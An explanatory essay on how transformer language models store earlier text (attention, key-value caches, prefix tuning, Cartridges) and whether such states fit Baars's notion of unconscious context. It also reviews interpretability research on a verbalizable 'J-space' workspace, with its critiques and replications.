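# System prompts, conversation history and cached hidden state as candidate unconscious contexts in language models

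## How a transformer stores and uses earlier text

A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. The text it has before it at that point is its prompt, which consists of the system prompt that a developer places ahead of the conversation, the conversation so far, and the latest message. In the psychologist Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, the mind has many specialised unconscious processes and a workspace of limited capacity, whose current content is conscious and available to many of those processes at once. Baars describes an unconscious context as a representation that shapes conscious experience without itself being conscious, and that persists from one experience to the next. To judge whether any part of a prompt fits that description, we first need to know how a sentence from several thousand tokens back can affect the next word. In a transformer,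 the design behind most current language models, it can do so by only one route.

### From tokens to the next word

The model first converts each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers (several thousand in a large model). It then passes these vectors, one per token position, through a stack of layers. Researchers call the vector at each position, as it is updated, the residual stream. Each component of a layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in. As the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, the stream at any layer therefore equals the starting vector plus everything that components have added so far. Before the first layer, the vector holds little more than the token's identity. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws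 the next token from them.

Most components of a transformer work within a single position. The exception is attention, a weighted retrieval of stored vectors from earlier positions, which is different from attention in psychology. Each layer runs many attention heads in parallel. A head that updates position i can read only from that position and earlier ones, a rule that *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) writes as j ≤ i, where j is the position being read.

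A head has three matrices, which it acquires in training. Multiplying the residual stream by them gives three shorter vectors at each position: a query, a key and a value. The query belongs to the position that is reading. The head compares it with the keys of all the positions it can read from, and the better a key matches, the more of that position's value comes through. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, gives the formula, which for a single query q is

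softmax(qKᵀ / √d) V

Here K is the stack of keys, V is the stack of values, and d is the number of entries in a key. The product qKᵀ is a list of match scores, one per position. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives positive weights that add up to one. The formula then uses these weights to average the values.

Suppose the system prompt consists of three tokens, "Answer in French", and an attention head computes its output at a later position, just before the reply begins. Each key has four entries, so √d is 2, and each value has two entries. The numbers are invented, and the sum leaves out all other positions, including the reading position, to keep the example short. The query is (2, 0, 2, 0).

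| Stored token | Key | Query times key | Divided by 2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | (1, 0, 0, 3) | 2 | 1 | 0.114 | (0, 10) |
| in | (0, 2, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.042 | (5, 5) |
| French | (2, 1, 1, 0) | 6 | 3 | 0.844 | (10, 0) |

The weighted average of the values is (8.65, 1.35), which is mostly the value stored at "French". The head multiplies this average by another learned matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at the reading position, where later layers can use it. Without the division by 2, "French" would have taken 98% of the weight. Longer keys tend to give larger scores, so without scaling, nearly all the weight would go to one position. *Attention Is All You Need* notes that, for long keys, unscaled dot products do worse than another way of computing the match.

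If the query changes to (0, 0, 0, 2) and everything else stays the same, the weights become 0.844 for "Answer", 0.114 for "in" and 0.042 for "French". The output is then (0.99, 9.01), nearly the reverse of the previous output. What is stored is the same in both cases, so an earlier word's contribution depends on the query as well as on the word.

### The key-value cache

A new token doesn't change the keys and values at earlier positions, because those positions can't read it. The software that runs the model therefore stores them in memory, in the key-value cache, instead of recomputing them. Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, divide generation into two phases. During prefill, the model processes the prompt and fills the cache. During decoding, it produces the reply token by token and adds an entry to the cache for each.

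Caching greatly reduces the computation needed to generate text. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens and a reply of 200, a model without a cache would have to reprocess the whole text for every new token. It would process 1,000 positions for the first token, 1,001 for the second and so on, for a total of 219,900. With a cache it processes 1,199. The cache takes up a lot of memory, however, because every layer keeps its own keys and values for every position. Eyuboglu and colleagues report that the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA needs 84 gigabytes to answer one question about a text of 128,000 tokens. Long texts also slow the model down, because each new query has to go through the entire cache. On a single H100 chip, the peak output of the smaller 8-billion-parameter model falls by a factor of 77 when the text grows from 1,000 to 120,000 tokens.

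For an ordinary text prompt, the cache is the form in which the text affects the model's computation, and it holds no information beyond what the text and the model's weights already determine. Treating this hidden state as a further candidate for an unconscious context would therefore count the prompt twice. Anyone who has the text and the weights can delete the cache and compute it again, apart from some rounding error. This includes the states for the model's own earlier replies, because the transcript records which words the model sampled.

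Baars (1988), in *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness*, makes a similar distinction for people. Psychologists often use "context" to mean a person's physical surroundings, but Baars reserves the word for the inner representation, because surroundings affect experience only if the nervous system represents them. By that rule, the cache is the right thing to test, and the characters of the system prompt are part of the surroundings. Baars also focuses on the inner representation because it preserves past information that current surroundings no longer supply. This reason doesn't apply to an ordinary cache, because the text it was computed from is still in the input.

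Some methods save memory by dropping cache entries that later positions rarely use, which brings the cache closer to an unconscious context. The remaining entries were computed while the dropped ones were still readable, so they can carry traces of words that the model has no other way to reach.

The rule that positions read only backwards has a consequence for system prompts in particular. Since the system prompt comes first, its stored states are identical whatever the user then asks. A company can compute them once and reuse them for every customer. The influence runs one way: the system prompt shapes the vectors at every position of the user's message, and the user's message changes nothing in the system prompt's entries. (This is a property of models that write text from left to right. Some older designs include an encoder that reads in both directions, and there every stored vector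 depends on the whole input.)

In Baars's theory, conscious events also affect the unconscious contexts that shape them. A surprising event can break up a context, whose parts then regroup to accommodate the surprise. One of the book's examples is the sentence "The ship sailed past the harbor sank." Readers take "sailed" for the main verb and have to revise that reading when they reach "sank." A transformer computes its vectors for "sailed" before "sank" arrives and never changes them afterwards, so any repair has to go into the vectors for "sank" and later words. The reply may be just as good, but it depends on the newer vectors outweighing the old ones, which remain in place.

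LLaMA's 84-gigabyte cache for 128,000 tokens works out to roughly 650 kilobytes per token, while the text of a token takes up only a few bytes on disk. A cache entry therefore holds much more than a word and its position. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic estimated how much of a model's internal state corresponds to words it is disposed to say. They split the vectors for a range of concepts into a part made from directions linked to such words, which they call the J-space, and a remainder. The word-linked part held a median of 6 to 7% of the variance. For the model's activations in general, it never held more than 10%.

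Most of what the model carries forward from earlier text therefore has no verbal label that this method can find. Some of it may still be nameable, because the method detects only concepts with a single-token name, and a concept such as "prompt injection" shows up in pieces. The measurement also applies to the residual stream, whereas keys and values are projections of that stream. A given head's projection may keep more of the nameable part or less of it.

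### Stored states with no text behind them

If the cache of a text prompt contains no information beyond the text, the interesting caches are those that were not produced from text. Engineers have been making such caches since 2021.

Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, wanted language models to turn tables of data into sentences without retraining the models themselves. In preliminary trials, GPT-2 and BART failed when told to summarise a table in one sentence, and only the far larger GPT-3 succeeded. Li and Liang instead placed a short prefix of "virtual tokens" before the table, ten by default. A model normally computes the activations at each position from the token there and the activations before it, but a prefix position has no actual token, and its activations are trainable parameters. Training adjusted these parameters to improve the outputs and left the rest of the model frozen.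 In GPT-2 these activations are pairs of keys and values, so a prefix is a set of cache entries that an optimiser sets directly.

With about 0.1% as many trainable numbers as full retraining, the prefix matched full retraining on three table-to-text datasets. It did somewhat worse at summarizing news articles. On ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a human-written summary, the prefix scored 35.05 and full retraining scored 37.25. With 2% as many trainable numbers as full retraining, the prefix scored 36.05.

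A soft prompt applies the same idea at the model's input layer. The survey *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021) describes it as removing the requirement that a prompt's vectors be those of real words. Later in 2021, Lester and colleagues used this version under the name prompt tuning. They trained only the prompt's input vectors and let the model compute the vectors in the layers above.

Khashabi and colleagues, in *Prompt Waywardness* (2021), gave reasons to expect nonsense from looking up the nearest real word to each vector in a soft prompt. Training from different random starting points produces different soft prompts for the same task, and the nearest words tend to look irrelevant to it. They also hypothesized that, for any sentence on any subject, there should be a soft prompt close to the sentence's vectors that performs a given task almost as well as the best one and yet translates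 back into that sentence. A prompt could then make a model classify film reviews while its nearest words were instructions for something else entirely. If the hypothesis is right, the words nearest to a soft prompt are no evidence of what it does.

More recent work targets documents instead of tasks. A 100,000-token filing needs a huge cache every time a company's staff ask a question about it. Eyuboglu and colleagues froze the model and trained a much smaller cache, called a Cartridge, to replace the document. They first trained the cache to predict the document's own text. It reproduced the document perfectly with 107 times less memory, but it handled nearly all other requests badly. They succeeded by having the model generate synthetic question-and-answer conversations about the document, then training the cache so that the model's next-token probabilities matched those it gives with the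 full text in its prompt. On long-document benchmarks, these caches matched the quality of the full text with 38.6 times less memory. Two separately trained Cartridges can also be combined in one prompt, and the model can answer questions that draw on both.

*Cartridges at Scale* (2026) extends the training of these caches to large collections of documents, at compression ratios between 10 and 100. *Learned Structure in Cartridges* (2025) examines the two halves of a cache, the keys and the values, by swapping only the trained keys between caches for different tasks. It concludes that the keys work as routers that one cache can share with another. If so, the values would hold most of what is specific to a document.

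*Cartridges++* (2026) found that an ordinary long text in the prompt slightly interferes with a model's answers to unrelated questions. A trained cache interferes more, even though answers about its own document remain faithful. The paper's remedy is a router that determines, for each query, whether to load the cache.

In some respects, such states plainly fit Baars's account of unconscious context better than text does. A trained prefix preserves results of past experience that nothing in the current prompt supplies, which an ordinary cache does not. It commits the model to one way of handling whatever comes next, much as Baars describes an unconscious context as committed to a stable way of processing. It also contains no sentence that the model could quote. The interference in *Cartridges++* loosely resembles what Baars calls fixedness, where an assumption that works well in one setting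 is a hindrance in another.

Still, I would not want the argument to rest on the fact that nobody can read these vectors.

Baars's criterion depends on the system that has the representation, not on whether outsiders can decipher it. In cases of fixedness, outsiders can usually recognize assumptions that the subject cannot, since these are "unconscious to the subject, though they may be obvious to outside observers."

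A Cartridge contains no readable text, but it is trained to make the model answer as though the document were in its context, so the model can state facts from it on request. Baars uses this kind of reportability to identify conscious content. A task prefix is a more promising candidate for an unconscious context, because it steers the output without supplying facts to state. Li and Liang measured the quality of the table summaries GPT-2 produced with a prefix, but those measurements do not show whether GPT-2 could have reported anything about what was steering it.

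### A store without decay

A stored key and value have no effect until a query matches them. In "activity-silent" accounts of working memory, the brain can similarly hold an item briefly in temporary changes to its synapses, without neurons firing to maintain it, until a suitable cue brings it back. Gurnee and colleagues compare transformer attention to this kind of memory and point to a known mathematical relationship between the two mechanisms.

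One experiment shows that a model can carry information without expressing it until later. Researchers added the internal direction for "lightning" at positions in a user's message, and the model named lightning only at the point in its reply where the conversation called for a report.

The comparison has limits, which Gurnee and colleagues also set out. Human working memory is small and fades within seconds. A transformer's store is lossless, so the model has no need to keep a thought active in order to have it later. They suggest that what occupies a model's workspace may therefore jump about more from one token to the next than human thought does from moment to moment. (By workspace they mean the small set of representations that many processes in the model can use at once.)

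Although storage is lossless, retrieval can lose information, because a head receives a weighted average of values in which many other entries can obscure a relevant one. The interference from long texts suggests that this does happen. A head is also limited by depth, since it can use only what earlier positions had computed by the layer below its own. If the model computes a result near the top of the stack at one position, the lower layers at later positions cannot access it unless the model outputs the result as a token, which it then processes as input.

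In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) think that a language model's sense of time is probably very unlike a human's, because all past tokens, even distant ones, are "equally and jointly available" to attention. Both are neuroscientists who helped develop the brain-based version of Baars's global workspace theory.

A standard transformer can access all the earlier text in its cache equally well. The attention formula contains no term for age, and an entry from 50,000 tokens ago is as exact as one from the last sentence. But the model does not use all entries equally. The softmax assigns them very unequal weights, and since the model also receives information about position, training can teach a head to favour recent text. Some other designs do not provide equal access, because they shrink the cache by letting heads read only selected positions,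 or replace it with a memory of fixed size.

A transformer still differs considerably from Baars's human cases. Baars quotes the psychologist Paul Fraisse, who says that a listener interprets the present clause in light of earlier sentences but has kept only a general idea of them. The earlier sentences themselves have left consciousness. In a transformer they remain in full, and the model can usually repeat them word for word.

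### Whether an unread store counts

A stored entry whose key matches no current query is close to what Baars calls a "potential context". In one of the book's diagrams, potential contexts sit among the specialised unconscious processors and currently have no control over the workspace. A conscious content can evoke one of them, which then competes for control.

In a more helpful footnote in the same chapter, Baars allows that being an unconscious context may be a relation rather than a kind of thing. For example, the visual system's assumption that light comes from above is contextual "with respect to" the hollow look of a moon crater. If being an unconscious context is a relation, a cache sitting in memory between two messages is not yet one, because it has nothing to be contextual with respect to. It becomes a candidate when an attention head reads it and the result affects what enters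 the workspace.

In a running model, though, attention draws on nearly every entry. A softmax weight is never exactly zero, and even "in" got 4% in the worked example. Later prompt tokens also attend to earlier ones during prefill, so by the time the reply begins, "Answer in French" has already affected the vectors of the user's question. A head that attends only to the question therefore still picks up some of the instruction. The practical issue is how much influence an entry has.

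The cache influences how the model processes new text, but it does not match the rest of Baars's account well. Baars describes an unconscious context as a coalition of specialised processors that has ready access to the workspace and shapes incoming material according to its own habits. In a transformer, the attention heads and other components do the processing, using weights fixed in training, while the cache entries only supply what the heads read. Those weights seem a better counterpart for many of Baars's examples, such as a reader's childhood learning of the difference between "d" and "b". The closest equivalent to a coalition is a set of heads together with the cache entries they are reading.

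Entries also get into the store differently. Baars argues that it takes a distinctive conscious experience to bring a new unconscious context into play, and that repeated material fades from consciousness as the system adapts to it. Prefill writes an entry for every token, whether or not anything about it reached the workspace, and does the same each time a sentence is repeated. Baars also expects an unconscious context to be consistent and to resist changes that would make it less so, but a cache can hold contradictory instructions, such as "Answer in French" and "Answer in German", indefinitely.

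Transformers fit Baars's account better on competition. Within one attention head, the attention weights add up to one, so an entry can gain weight only if others lose it. Across heads, many entries can act at the same time, and their effects add up in the residual stream. Baars similarly describes several unconscious contexts constraining a single conscious content, while rival contexts could take over later.

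The remaining condition is that the representation be unconscious while it acts, which we can't determine from how the model stores text. When an attention head puts 84% of its weight on "French", the model may continue in French, or it may reply that its instructions tell it to use French. The same stored vectors can contribute to both replies, but the model reports the instruction only in the second.

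## Evidence for a workspace inside language models

A representation can be an unconscious context only if there is a workspace outside which it stays. Psychologists mostly determine what is in a person's workspace by asking the person. They count something as conscious if the person can report it, and as unconscious if it affects the person but can't be reported. A language model can also answer such questions, but its answer is more generated text, which may be unrelated to whatever produced the earlier text.

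*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by researchers at Anthropic in July 2026, starts with the representations that a model could put into words. It then tests whether these behave like the contents of a workspace in other ways: whether the model can keep them active when instructed to, reasons with them, passes them to many different operations, and does routine processing without them. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, with some checks on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5.

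### The Jacobian lens

Suppose we add a small amount of some vector to the residual stream at one layer and one token position. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final vectors at that position and every later one, and therefore the scores of the words the model might write there. If the change is small enough, its effect is proportional to its size, so a matrix called the Jacobian can describe it. Each number in the matrix is the rate at which one entry of the final vector changes with one entry of the earlier vector.

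The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, averages this matrix over many cases:

J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ]

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the residual stream at the last layer and position t′, which is either t or a later position. E stands for the average over both positions and over 1,000 prompts that resemble pretraining text. To read an activation, Gurnee and colleagues multiply it by this matrix, normalize the result and apply W_U, the model's own matrix for turning final vectors into word scores:

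lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The output is a ranked list of tokens. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is the J-lens vector for one token, the direction at layer ℓ that on average makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later.

The averaging matters because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes what a concept makes the model more likely to say in general with how the model uses the concept in that prompt. If a prompt asks how many legs a spider has, strengthening the "spider" direction might mainly raise the score of "8". These local uses differ across a thousand unrelated prompts, so averaging cancels them out and leaves the tendency to say "spider".

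An older method, the logit lens, skips the Jacobian and applies W_U directly, which gives poor readings in earlier layers. Another, the tuned lens, trains a map from each layer to the model's output, and it tends to show the answer before the model has worked it out. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, explains why in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of three responses that Anthropic invited. A trained map learns to predict what the model will probably be thinking about by the last layer, including anything it has yet to work out. A Jacobian measures the effect of a tiny change, which is too small to trigger that further processing.

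A model has more tokens in its vocabulary than entries in its residual stream, so some mixture of J-lens vectors could reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of mixtures that use only a few vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. Any activation is then the sum of the nearest point in the J-space and a remainder. The same units carry both, so the J-space is not a separate part of the network.

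### Swaps and ablations

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language summary of the research, explains that the researchers also edited what they read because a readout by itself could be like a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it.

In a swap, they exchange the amounts of two concepts in an activation. If V holds the two J-lens vectors, V⁺ is its pseudoinverse (which recovers the amounts) and σ switches two numbers, the edit is

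h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c), where c = V⁺h

Suppose the "Soccer" and "Rugby" vectors each have length one and are at right angles. If an activation measures 5 along "Soccer" and 1 along "Rugby", then after the swap it measures 1 along "Soccer" and 5 along "Rugby". The rest of the activation stays the same.

An ablation removes content without replacing it. The researchers found the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position across a band of layers and removed the activation's projection onto each. They left in place the vectors for any token among the unedited model's ten most likely next tokens, because removing those could have stopped the model from outputting an answer it had already computed.

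### Report and reasoning

In the simplest experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the readout just before the model answered "Soccer". When they replaced the "Soccer" component with "Rugby", the model said it had been thinking of rugby. They repeated this for fourteen categories, such as countries and animals, always swapping in an item from outside the model's ten most likely answers. The new item reached the top five in 88% of trials.

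That result is less surprising than it looks, because the lens was built from directions that make a model say particular words. Gurnee and colleagues therefore tested whether any other representation of the same concept would work as well. They recorded the model's activation just before it replied to "Tell me about" followed by a concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split the resulting vector into its J-space part, the 6 to 7% of the variance mentioned earlier, and the rest. They then repeated the swaps with each part, scaled to equal strength. The J-space part brought the new item into the top five in 59% of trials, and the rest did so in 5%. Even those 5% seem to have depended on the J-space, because the success rate fell to zero when the researchers held the relevant J-lens coordinates at their original values so that later layers could not write the concept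 back in.

The results on reasoning depend less on how the lens was built, because the edited word is one the model never says. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers "8", and "spider" appears in the readout at intermediate layers. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changes the answer to "6". On 50 two-step questions like this one, swapping the unspoken middle step produced the matching new answer in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

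Swaps of the middle step worked at earlier layers than swaps of the answer itself, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that swapping the "spider" vector doesn't change the answer directly, as it could if the vector contained a little of "8". The researchers also built vectors for the middle steps without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that hint at the same thing in different ways. The J-space part of these vectors held only 10 to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 trials. Swapping the rest of the vector changed the answer in 28%, and in only 6% when the J-space coordinates were held fixed.

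In Baars's theory, content in the workspace is available to many processes at once. To test for this, the researchers used one edit, France to China, on prompts that asked for the country's capital, language and continent. The answers became Beijing, Chinese and Asia. Across sixteen such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, and 101 did at double strength. Most failures came where the original concept was only weakly present in the readout. Swaps worked most reliably for countries and poorly for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the workspace, or it may represent them in directions that don't match the tokens for those numbers. The evidence for a shared representation is therefore good for countries but much weaker for numbers.

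### Processing that bypasses the workspace

A workspace also needs processing that happens outside it. Gurnee and colleagues looked for such processing by giving the model different tasks that depend on the same piece of information.

In the first experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish that never states its language. The researchers then swapped "Spanish" for "French" across the tokens of the question. The model said the language was French when asked, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. It also still noticed a French sentence that the researchers had inserted into the text. The pattern held across eight passages, and the name of the language appeared in the readouts about equally often in all the tasks.

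The second experiment had Sonnet 4.5 continue passages with fixed line lengths, which requires tracking how many characters are on each line. While the model did this, there were essentially no numbers in the J-space, and a swap that turned counts in the forties into counts in the sixties did not change the line breaks. When asked how long the line was, the model answered "46", and numbers appeared in the readout at twenty positions. The same swap changed the answer to "65". When asked only for the first letter of the count, the model answered "F", which the swap changed to "S". The same pattern held over eleven passages.

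| Information | Task | In the J-space? | Does a swap change the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language of the passage | Name it, or name an author | Yes | Yes |
| Language of the passage | Continue the text, or spot a foreign sentence | Yes | No |
| Width of the line | State it, or give its first letter | Yes | Yes |
| Width of the line | Break the line in the right place | No | No |

The second and fourth rows are easy to confuse. When the model continues a Spanish passage, "Spanish" is present in the J-space, but the model doesn't use that copy, so it must rely on some other representation of the language. When the model breaks lines, it uses the line count, but the count is absent from the J-space. This absence is informative because the lens can read line counts when a question calls for them.

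The line count is thus a good example of a representation that works outside the workspace. It is more like one of Baars's unconscious specialised processors than an unconscious context, because Baars requires an unconscious context to shape what is conscious, and so far we know only that the count shapes a line break. As the Spanish passage shows, if a system prompt contains an instruction to write in French and "French" appears in the readout, it doesn't follow that the model is using that content to obey the instruction.

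The researchers also ablated the J-space as a whole while Sonnet 4.5 performed fourteen tasks. Even under the heaviest ablation, the model kept nearly all of its score on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification, judging grammar, finding the odd one out, and extracting answers from a passage. Its score on multi-step questions fell to near zero, and it scored well below an intact Haiku 4.5 on translation, summarizing, analogies, a letter-substitution cipher, sonnets, and open trivia questions. Its score on school mathematics problems fell much less when it could write out its steps, presumably because it could then store intermediate results in its written output.

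Ablating the J-space changed the next word far less on ordinary documents than on multi-step questions. The exceptions include places where the right word depended on the topic of a clinical paper or the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. In those places, the ablated model wrote something fluent but generic. An unstated grasp of what kind of text this is therefore seems to be part of the workspace's content in these cases, even though it would be a natural candidate for an unconscious context.

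The boundary between the two groups of tasks is uneven. Performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions held up after the ablation and performance on open trivia questions did not, although both test recall of facts. Gurnee and colleagues say that they cannot predict whether a given task will need the J-space, and they suggest that "automatic" could be defined, for a language model, as not needing it. That definition would make it trivially true that automatic processing bypasses the J-space. Cases like line breaking are safer evidence for the claim, because we would have called them routine without the definition.

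Some judgements also lie outside the J-space. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a case measured by how often a model gave an accepting answer. Exchanging only the J-space part of the relevant state left the acceptance rate at 45 to 47%, whether that part was made of 5 J-lens vectors or 200. Exchanging only the remainder lowered the rate to zero, as did exchanging the full state. The J-space at that position held words such as "but", "incorrectly" and "instead", which the paper describes as narration. An equally large random change lowered acceptance by at most 18 percentage points, so damage alone doesn't explain the result. But the result does depend on how the state is divided. When a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break activations into recurring features, was used instead, both parts had a large effect.

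### Capacity and entry

Baars's workspace has a limited capacity. Gurnee and colleagues estimated the J-space's capacity by rebuilding activations from J-lens vectors, adding one at a time until the next vector improved the reconstruction no more than a random direction would. The median was about 25 vectors.

Estimates for human working memory are lower, at around three or four items. Dehaene and Naccache think the estimate of 25 is too high, because many of the active words are facets of one object or scene. Tests with lists of words support this, putting the number of unrelated items at one or two per layer and about six across all layers. Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long worry that the count could instead be too low, because it would miss any concept that has no token of its own. Capacity is therefore limited, but nobody has a reliable figure for it.

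Dehaene and Naccache suggest that the J-space at any moment may be best understood as a single "state of mind" or "context", citing Baars for the second term. "Context" is an awkward label because in Baars's usage an unconscious context shapes the workspace's contents from outside, whereas the J-space is by construction the part of the model's state that the model is ready to put into words.

The J-space functions as a workspace only in the layers from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model. These layers hold the more abstract and lasting content that the experiments above manipulated. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are mostly noise, and in the last few they switch to the word the model is about to write.

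In the brain, entry to the workspace is abrupt. As a stimulus gets stronger, activity stays local until it crosses a threshold, then suddenly spreads and sustains itself. Neuroscientists call this ignition, and Dehaene and Naccache objected that an early draft of the research had not shown it. Gurnee and colleagues then tested for it by replacing the vector for a country's name with a blend of two countries, at the end of sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In early layers, the activation followed the proportions of the blend fairly smoothly. From about 38% of the model's depth onward, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched between them at a threshold.

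This partly answers the objection, and the flip occurs at the depth where the J-space starts to carry content. But the whole activation flips, with the J-space only slightly ahead. A gate that admitted some representations to the workspace and left the others graded would produce a different pattern.

In *The Ignition Index*, Rahbar (2026) trained simple classifiers on each layer of twelve models to detect things like grammatical agreement, then measured how steeply the classifiers' accuracy rose from one layer to the next. The average steepness was 130.0 for standard transformers and 68.7 for Mamba models, which have no attention. Rahbar takes this as support for the idea that attention works like a global broadcast.

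This result calls for caution because ignition is a threshold in stimulus strength, whereas the index measures steepness across layers. Rahbar also varied input strength and predicted that stronger input would give steeper curves, but it did not do so consistently. Three of the four predictions made in advance did not hold as stated. The averages are also hard to reconcile with the two Mamba models' individual scores of 111.5 and 78.9, since an average over the same measurements should lie between them.

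A larger gap is that nobody knows what determines whether a representation enters the J-space. The task clearly matters, since line counts enter when a question calls for them. In experiments that paired two questions with one passage, the name of the passage's verb tense also entered when the question called for it. Gurnee and colleagues think something like selective attention is at work, but they have not found the mechanism. This is the most important gap for Baars's theory, because influencing what enters the workspace is a large part of what an unconscious context is supposed to do.

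### A set, a stream or a workspace

Butlin and colleagues separate three claims, each stronger than the last, that bear on whether "workspace" is the right word. The first is that a model has a privileged set of representations, which it can report, reason with and use flexibly. The second is that these representations form a privileged stream, held together by something such as shared mechanisms that let them in and pass them on. The third is that the stream is a global workspace as global workspace theory describes it. That would require specialised modules working in parallel, a bottleneck between them, broadcast of the contents to all of them, and selection of new contents that depends on the current ones.

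They consider the first claim well supported. They see promising signs for the second but are not convinced. A mere set of representations could produce many of the same results if, for example, unrelated mechanisms made some available because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with stories. The reasoning experiments are some evidence against this, because they show earlier contents influencing later ones.

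The best structural evidence for a stream concerns broadcast. Gurnee and colleagues found that the network's feedforward blocks, which process each position separately, amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. They also identified the 1% of attention heads that copy J-lens vectors between positions most strongly and faithfully. When they switched off those heads, 67% of the top 25 words in the readout stayed in the top 25 at the worst-affected layers, compared with 86% when they switched off randomly chosen heads. The model's next word changed at 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the randomly chosen heads. So the heads they identified mainly affect the J-space and have little direct effect on what the model writes.

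Butlin and colleagues reply that these are averages, which would look much the same if each head relayed only a fragment of the J-space. They also point out that the lens is likely to pick out influential directions, so the wide influence of J-lens vectors doesn't show that they work through a common mechanism.

On the third claim, Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that there is no evidence of distinct modules. Broadcast in a brain also relies on loops that feed activity back, and a transformer has none within a single pass through its layers. Gurnee and colleagues reply that a deep stack of layers can do anything a loop can do in the same number of steps, and that a model also reads back the words it has written. Butlin and colleagues do not object to the term "global workspace" and note that the theory's picture of neat modules may be an idealization even for people.

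Dehaene and Naccache are more enthusiastic. They call the finding a landmark in consciousness research because it provides a mechanistic version of their theory that researchers can test. They find it most interesting that the counterpart to the workspace emerged from training without anyone designing it. They also describe a test they proposed. In animals, learning that one signal predicts another seems to require conscious access when there is a delay between the two. To test the model, the researchers used word sequences whose first word determines the last, such as "violin" and "river", with distractor words in between. In preliminary results, the model could still complete adjacent pairs after the J-space was ablated, but it was impaired when the gaps were longer.

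An unconscious context has to lie outside the workspace. The weakest claim is enough to give "outside" a meaning, because it separates what a model can report and reason with from what it can't. But Baars also says that unconscious contexts compete for control of the workspace and that the winner constrains whatever comes next, which only makes sense if the workspace's contents belong to one stream.

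### Replications on open models

Anthropic ran all of its experiments on its own models, which outsiders cannot inspect. Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights. They built the lens from only 25 prompts.

The results were mixed. Tests in which the model works across languages or corrects typos replicated well. Swaps like those in the "think of a sport" test had a weak effect in the right direction. The layers fell into bands, though less cleanly than in Claude. On two-step questions, swapping the middle step had an effect, but swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy, with pairs such as France and Paris whose directions are closely related. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, which Nanda says could be due to mistakes in the replication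 or to a weaker model.

Nanda is nevertheless persuaded that models have a "cognitive space" for intermediate results and that the lens gives approximate access to it, but takes no strong position on whether this space resembles a global workspace. The failed tests matter more for whether it resembles a global workspace than for whether it exists and the lens can approximately access it.

Later results for reasoning are somewhat better. In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, Wang and Reid (2026) cite their earlier research on the same Qwen model, where a slightly different edit redirected 47 of 90 two-step answers. On Pythia, a transformer about a tenth of the size, they redirected only 5 of 90. Pythia answered only 19 of the 90 questions correctly before the edit, so there was little reasoning to redirect.

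*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports the effect of adding J-lens vectors for chosen words halfway through the layers of 19 language models with between 410 million and 14 billion parameters. In 18 of the models, the chosen word rose to the top of a list of 1,500 candidates for at least 92% of the words tested. The exception, Qwen3-8B, reached 52% at that depth and 98.7% at a later layer. This confirms that the lens finds the directions it is designed to find in a wide range of models, but it doesn't show that the models reason with those directions.

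### Concepts without a token, and relations between concepts

Gurnee and colleagues expect that some of their swaps failed because the J-lens can identify only concepts that have a single token, and they describe an early extension to phrases. Butlin and colleagues argue more generally that if a model has a true workspace, the J-space probably overlaps with it only in part, because a vocabulary includes items that don't belong in a workspace (several spellings of "dog", and bits of punctuation) and lacks some that do.

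Qwen's vocabulary includes single Chinese tokens for whole phrases. Nanda's group found that tokens meaning "what does it mean" and "this sentence" appeared in the readout after ambiguous text, such as an unexpected line break that might signal a poem. When the researchers steered the model away from these directions, it missed puns it had previously caught. For example, it read "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" as a remark about nutrition. The finding is preliminary, and simply ablating the tokens had little effect. But it suggests that other models may have comparable states that the readout misses because no single English token expresses them. A representation may therefore be in the workspace even if it is missing from the readout.

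The lens also returns a list of words with no structure. "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" involve the same concepts but differ in who does what to whom. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) tested whether the workspace contains these roles in a form that the model uses. Interventions in the workspace had no effect on how the model assigned roles. Control interventions did work, which makes a faulty method a less likely explanation. In two of the three models, however, pushing along the same directions had a narrow effect on the model's statements about roles. The representations that influence these statements can apparently differ from those the model uses to work out who did what.

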